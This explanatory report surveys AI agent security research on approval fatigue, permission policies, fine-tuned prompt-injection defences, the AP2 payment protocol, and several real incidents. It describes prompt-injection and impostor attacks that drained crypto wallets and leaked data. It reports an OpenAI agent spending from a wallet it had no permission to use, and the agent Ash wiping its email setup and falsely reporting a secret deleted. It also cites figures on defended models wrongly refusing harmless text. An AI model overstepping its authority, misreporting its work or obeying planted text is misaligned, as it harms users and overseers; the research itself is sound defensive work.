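Claude Code originally asked by default before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to read.

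Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows the effect within a single session. The testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, blocking about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue can explain the fall, but not why the testers blocked so few commands at the start. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

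Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests, but outside research has found a similar pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't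 (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

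In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong preferences.

### Asking only about high-risk actions

Patlan and colleagues object that confirming actions by hand defeats the purpose of automation, even when people read the confirmation requests. The owner of an agent that trades overnight doesn't want to wake up to approve every trade.

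Developers can reply that only high-risk actions need human review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Reviewing only high-risk actions suits coding agents, because a developer can undo most edits, but it helps less with a cryptocurrency agent, because every transfer is irreversible. Its developer would need a narrower test, such as asking only about new recipients or large amounts.

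Anthropic has reduced the number of permission requests in two ways. The first was a sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands freely, provided it stays within certain folders and contacts only approved servers. This cut requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, so restrictions can reduce interruptions as well as cause them. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks needing access to the network or the host computer break its isolation.

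The second was auto mode, in which another model reviews any action that fixed rules don't already allow. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, where an attacker's text would be. In Anthropic's tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. After a wrong block, Claude normally just tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

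People don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to allow or deny every action, and another decided only on the actions that a model escalated. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

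| Measure | Decide on every action | Model escalates | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. Their approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the others, because "never" rules removed some requests before anyone saw them. Nobody in the experiment had real money at stake, either. Still, the results give little support to the idea that users will protect themselves if developers let them write the rules.

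### Deriving a policy from the user's request

A language model could instead write a new set of rules for each task, as it already does in Progent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how much legitimate work a similar system blocks.

Before the agent reads any outside data, a model (GPT-5.2 in the tests) receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and the full list of tools. It writes a plan, called an intent graph, in which each step lists the permitted tools, any conditions on their arguments, and the steps that must come before it. Because the model hasn't seen any outside data, text planted there can't add to the plan.

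Ordinary code then checks every call. Let $F$ be the set of steps whose prerequisites are complete, $\Lambda(v)$ the tools permitted at step $v$, and $\Pi_v$ that step's condition on the arguments. A call with operation $o$ and arguments $a$ passes these checks if

$$\exists\, v \in F : \; o \in \Lambda(v) \;\wedge\; \Pi_v(a) = 1.$$

The code blocks a call if its tool is not in the plan or if the call comes too early, and flags a call if its arguments break a condition. In one test case, the user asks who is attending a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups, so when text planted in the event's description leads the agent to try to send an email, the code blocks the call.

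Shavit added two ways to reduce false alarms. First, tools that only read the user's own data skip the checks, because the harm comes when the agent later writes or sends something. Fetching a web page is still checked, since the address can carry data out. Second, calls that the code still blocks or flags go to a reviewing model, which is given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results. The model can run small calculations, such as checking whether a recipient appears in the request.

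Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks and counted an attack as successful if the audit would have allowed its first harmful call. The table leaves out the reviewing model.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks with a call blocked or flagged | Ordinary tasks with a call blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
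| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection, while checking the order in which tools are used takes the most work for the least gain. Exempting the user's own data nearly halved the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks through. When Shavit added the reviewing model to the design with this exemption, it approved 7 of the 28 ordinary calls it saw and none of the 226 harmful ones. The model took about 3.6 seconds per call, while the code's own checks take a few millionths of a second.

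Some of the remaining false alarms occur because the model's plan left out a tool that the task needed, which happened in about 15% of ordinary tasks. AgentDojo's much simpler tool filter, in which a model picks the tools in advance, allowed 6.5% of attacks on the same tasks without reducing utility, so the more complex defence adds only a few percentage points of security. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on replaying old runs. A replay counts a blocked task as failed and a blocked attack as stopped, although a live agent might find another way to complete either.

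Shavit also ran the attack 20 times on an undefended agent with GPT-5.2, and every attempt failed. An owner of a newer agent could therefore lose all the tasks the defence blocks and gain almost no protection against this attack. The audit also wouldn't do much to protect someone paying the plumber's invoice. The plan constrains only arguments that the request itself determines, so it would leave the account number open, and a doctored invoice could supply the attacker's. It would work better for "send 0.001 ETH to address A", where the plan can fix the recipient before the agent reads anything false.

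### When the policy-writing model is wrong

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems usually get their policies from a model call that nobody validates, so the code may enforce the wrong rule. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate 372 written access rules into code. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results passed every check. Breaking the work into steps, with automatic tests and repairs, raised this to 50.3%. Typical mistakes gave too much access. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" might become one for every nurse.

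Mistakes can also block legitimate work. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences on 15 open models, most small enough to run on a single machine, and had each model write its own policy, plan or program.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
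| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent's policies let hundreds of attacks through and also made the agents fail about a quarter of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. CaMeL's errors were safer, because a faulty program usually doesn't run at all, so the task fails but the user loses no money. These failures could be frequent, and with one model 68% of the programs didn't run. Larger models didn't write reliably better policies, but the largest tested had only 35 billion parameters, and Progent did much better with GPT-4o in its developers' own tests.

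CapLite, the researchers' own system, doesn't let a model decide what to permit. Code works out from the tool descriptions which arguments are sensitive, and accepts a recipient or an amount only if the user's request states it or the user confirms it. That stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as they did undefended. (The tests counted a request for confirmation as a failure, which explains a small part of the loss.)

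*Trident* (2026) takes a middle course. Its policy-writing model can choose from a library of preset rules and tighten them, but can't loosen them or write new ones. If the user says "at most $2,500", the model can lower a payment cap to that amount. The model's mistakes can do only as much damage as the preset rules allow, but a person still has to write those rules well.

### What training costs and who can use it

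A fine-tuning defence can require only modest computing power. Patlan and colleagues trained their model on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, going through about 5,200 examples three times. Many companies could do the same, although a business outside cryptocurrency would have to make its own examples. Training at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-Red takes much more computing power.

Access is the greater obstacle, because a developer who rents a model can retrain it only if the provider offers that service, and OpenAI is withdrawing its own. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start. In July OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, according to the email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have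 already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

Developers who rent a model mostly get the resistance its provider has trained into it, along with its wrongful refusals. They can still put a separately trained model in front of it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes one such filter, trained on only two processors in 300 steps.

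Wrong refusals were a serious problem in the earlier fine-tuning defences. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave models 61 harmless pieces of technical writing containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The undefended Llama and Mistral models refused none. Training with StruQ raised the refusal rate to 70.5% for Llama and 54.5% for Mistral, and training with SecAlign raised it to 24.6% and 36.1%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces such refusals to shortcuts learned in training. Models became more likely to treat text as an attack if it came near the end of a prompt, contained words common in attacks, or covered a topic missing from the training data.

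Some models failed on AgentDojo's tasks before they had read any outside text. The SecAlign models refused to take a first step 46% to 47% of the time, and about 70% of the StruQ models' first steps were malformed. Meta-SecAlign, the repaired version, produced a valid first step in 94.8% of tasks and finished almost as many tasks as an undefended Llama model. However, Li and Zhao seem to count a task as finished if the agent stops within ten steps, even if the result is wrong. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports AgentDojo's own scores for the same small version of Meta-SecAlign. The model did as well as its undefended base model on banking tasks, but completed only 28.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 52.4% for the base model.

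*RAISED* (2026) identifies a failure that matters more for payments. Models trained to distrust tool results sometimes skip a step that a tool result calls for, even though the user has authorised it. If the user asks such a model to pay the plumber's invoice, it might read the invoice and then not pay, because the request for £240 comes from the invoice.

### Which costs have fallen since 2025

Newer training methods do less damage to a model's ordinary ability. In RAISED, the model generates its own practice tasks, many of which require it to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result. The paper reports lower attack success with no loss of utility. The method in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* beat Meta-SecAlign on the banking and Slack tasks, though it completed fewer Slack tasks than the undefended model.

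Avoiding interruptions has also become cheaper, at least for coding agents. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans and stopped charging those users for the extra tokens it uses.

Strict limits on data flow still make agents much less useful. In the 2026 tests of wrong arguments, CaMeL completed about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. AuthorityFlow came much closer to the undefended agent, but only by relying on a model's judgement. Someone still has to decide what the rules should permit and check any policies that are written automatically.

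Supervising agents also remains hard work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

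## What real incidents and deployed agents show

Attackers now plant text for agents on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The existence of these sites does not show that any agent has paid. Well-documented losses are rarer than such attempts, and accounts of them often differ on the cause.

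### The 55 ETH loss

In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent an attacker about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000. *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH*, a page from the agent security vendor PointGuard AI, attributes a loss of 55.5 ETH to false memories in an ElizaOS agent. But the ElizaOS researchers moved only 0.001 ETH in their demonstration, and AIXBT runs on a different platform, Virtuals Protocol.

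AIXBT's operator, known as 0rxbt, called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* also records that the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts. The Block thought the attacker might instead have manipulated the agent through social media posts, and noted that no detailed technical account existed. Neither explanation involves a planted memory, so the loss isn't evidence about memory injection.

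### Four failures in 2026

In May 2026 someone took about $150,000 worth of a token called DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The trading service Bankr had created the wallet automatically. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered it and that Grok's account on X controlled it entirely, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker gave the wallet an NFT, a unique digital token, which reportedly helped unlock its transfer tools. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a payment command. This account comes partly from CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original post because it had been deleted. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked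 Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at up to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money has been returned.

In August, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa showed that a web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal data to an attacker's address. Encryption hid the page's instructions from filters, but Grok decrypted them when the user asked for a summary. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the attack still worked two months after a warning in June. The same week, a similar attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

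The other two cases involve no reported attacker. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes how Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to colleagues after several agents had shared one cloud computer. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June, an internal OpenAI model needed tokens to test its update to a cryptocurrency trading app on Sepolia, the test network from the ElizaOS demonstrations. When it couldn't get free tokens, it paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use, though the tokens had little real value.

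| Case | Was the operation permitted? | What went wrong | A limit that would probably have stopped it | Would a better-trained model have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT | Yes | The attacker gave orders through the operator's dashboard, if 0rxbt is right | Approved recipients, in a list the dashboard can't change | Probably not |
| Grok and Bankr | Yes, once the transfer tools were unlocked | A public reply counted as the owner's order | No transfers, or approved recipients only | Perhaps, by refusing to repeat the command |
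| Grok's leaked chats | Yes | Private data went to the attacker's address | Approved web addresses only | Perhaps, after decrypting the text |
| Grok Bot | Apparently | Bank data reached the wrong people | A separate computer for each agent | Perhaps, if it recognised the data as private |
| OpenAI's test wallet | No, but the agent was able to do it | The agent spent funds without authority | No access to the wallet | Yes, with training to respect limits on its authority |

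A short list of approved operations would have helped most with Grok's wallet. If nobody at xAI administered the wallet, it probably didn't need to make transfers, and permanently blocking them would have done little harm. Bankr apparently did withhold the transfer tools, but an outsider could unlock them with a gift. Under Progent's rule, permissions can expand only with approval, so the gift alone would not have unlocked the tools.

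Training would have been least likely to stop the attack on AIXBT, if the attacker did use the dashboard, because a model that has learned to rank its operator above strangers should obey a command from the operator's own controls. Against the attack on Grok's chats, though, a trained model has an advantage over a filter, because only the model processes the decrypted instructions.

Nobody is reported to have planted text for OpenAI's agent to read, so training it to ignore such text wouldn't have changed what it did. Yang and colleagues used training to reduce a similar behaviour, in which agents turned to more powerful tools after weaker ones failed.

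These cases became news because something went wrong, and three of the five involve Grok products, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents under more controlled conditions. They set up six agents on OpenClaw and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

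The agents could use their tools without restriction, run any command and rewrite their own standing instructions. The study also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. Its results therefore show how models behave with almost no external limits, but not how well such limits work. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to measure how often each happened.

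Several failures were mainly permission problems that software could have prevented by checking who was asking. One researcher, who didn't own the agent Ash, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of emails. Ash gave him 124 records, then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another researcher disabled an owner's email server by sending the agent more than ten large attachments, which a storage limit could have prevented.

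An impostor also took control of Ash by adopting its owner's display name on Discord. Ash spotted the trick in a channel where it had already been talking to the impostor, because the impostor's permanent Discord user ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to check it. Software could instead compare the IDs before the message reached the model.

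Other failures were more about judgement. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup after the researcher approved a drastic solution. It reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. A role check could have blocked this request from a stranger, but it wouldn't have stopped Ash from doing the same for its owner.

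The agent Jarvis refused to give a stranger a social security number from an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. A data-flow limit could have blocked both requests if someone had marked the number as private. Without that label, the model had to recognise that sending the email would also disclose the number.

Another attack combined both kinds of failure. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him and save a link to it in memory, but he kept the ability to edit the document. He later added rules telling Ash to try to shut down other agents. Ash refused about half the time, so he carried out an adaptive attack by hand, rewording the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. A rule that standing instructions may come only from files the owner controls would have stopped him, whatever wording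 he tried.

The agents also refused many unsafe requests. One refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents and rejected more than 14 variations on a fake command to turn off its safety rules. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. But agents running on the same model didn't always behave the same way. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, even though the researcher owned neither agent.

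Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from fundamental ones. Like David C, they consider prompt injection fundamental, and they give the impostor's attack as an example. This seems too pessimistic about the attack, since the permanent ID that exposed the impostor in one channel was also available in the other.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google divide the work

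OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all combine model training with other defenses. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, then uses Codex's sandbox and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. Anthropic combines training with a sandbox and auto mode, and leaves high-stakes changes to human review. Google treats Gemini's training as one of several layers of defense, while its CaMeL design relies more on ordinary software. All three companies acknowledge that some attacks or dangerous actions may still get through.

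These layers keep facing new attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets that included Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory.

Google takes the most pessimistic view of training in AP2, its protocol for agents that shop. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on signed limits to contain the harm.

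### What a signed purchase guarantees

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out how an agent can buy something on a person's behalf. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain how version 0.2, released in April 2026, works. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the final checkout, $J$. Two signed documents called mandates then refer to that record. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Both contain the same value:

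$$\text{checkout\_hash} = \text{transaction\_id} = H(J).$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns a record into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. If an attacker attaches the payment to a different cart, the fingerprints won't match and the payment will fail. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds that the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

A user who is present approves the final cart on a screen that no language model controls. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate in advance, which can set a maximum amount and list permitted payees. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check them against the user's limits. AP2's security document argues that these argument-level limits strictly bound the worst financial outcome.

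That bound depends on the open mandate's terms. Aviv and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims in its listing that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool doesn't name a payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. A second agent should object, but an update has loosened its instructions. The user accepts the merchant's explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80.

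Every signature in this example is valid, and the payment is within the signed limits. To prevent the overcharge, Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary software compare the ceiling with the user's original request, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum and state when the payee is unrestricted. They identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so their examples aren't thefts from real shoppers.

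### What merchants' text can still change

The first attacks on AP2 were small experiments. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and followed the protocol's first version. They hid an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, including six in which the product clearly didn't fit the request. When the user was the attacker, the agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials.

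Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran much larger tests on version 0.2. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, or the successor to that default, and put the attacks in merchants' product descriptions:

| What the merchant's text did | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Made the agent look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 cases |
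| Altered the contents or price of the cart | 56% of 50 cases |
| Persuaded the agent to choose a more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 cases |

The lookup attack is a case of parameter poisoning, since the agent uses the right tool with the wrong customer's email address. The attack happens before there is a cart or a mandate, so no signed limit applies. Louck and colleagues' solution is to have the agent supply only a session number instead of an email address, and the software then finds the logged-in customer.

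Signed limits can stop many altered purchases, but AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty. Louck and colleagues filled them in and ran AP2's checks on purchases that 27 models had made under attack:

| Change to the purchase | Purchases | Result with signed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price blocked all of them |
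| Extra item added, with the total unchanged | 597 | The limits allowed all of them |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | A tight ceiling blocked all of them, but a generous one didn't |

The extra items are easy to catch by comparing the cart with what the merchant displayed, but it is harder to catch a purchase that the merchant persuaded the agent to make. The merchant might claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and that the expensive one replaces it. The agent then buys a genuine product at its displayed price, and nothing in the signed record is inconsistent. Louck and colleagues' own defence, A-VIP, compares carts with displays, and this comparison blocked none of 68 such purchases.

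Training might help here, but teaching a model only to ignore commands wouldn't, because the merchant's claim contains no command. All 17 Google models tested were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. A company can choose a model that does this, but AP2's designers can't choose which models shops and customers use.

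Google's consumer assistant also responded differently to the same claim depending on how it arrived. It still recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted the most effective sentence into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it fetched the sentence from a web page. These small samples suggest that the assistant was better protected against claims in the user's messages than against claims in outside text that merchants control.

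A-VIP's remaining safeguard asks the user before the agent buys anything more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. It would have asked about all 68 purchases the agent was persuaded to make. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a premium product that didn't state a budget, but none of the eight that did. Stating a budget avoids these unnecessary questions, but a merchant could presumably still steer the agent towards a more expensive product within that budget.
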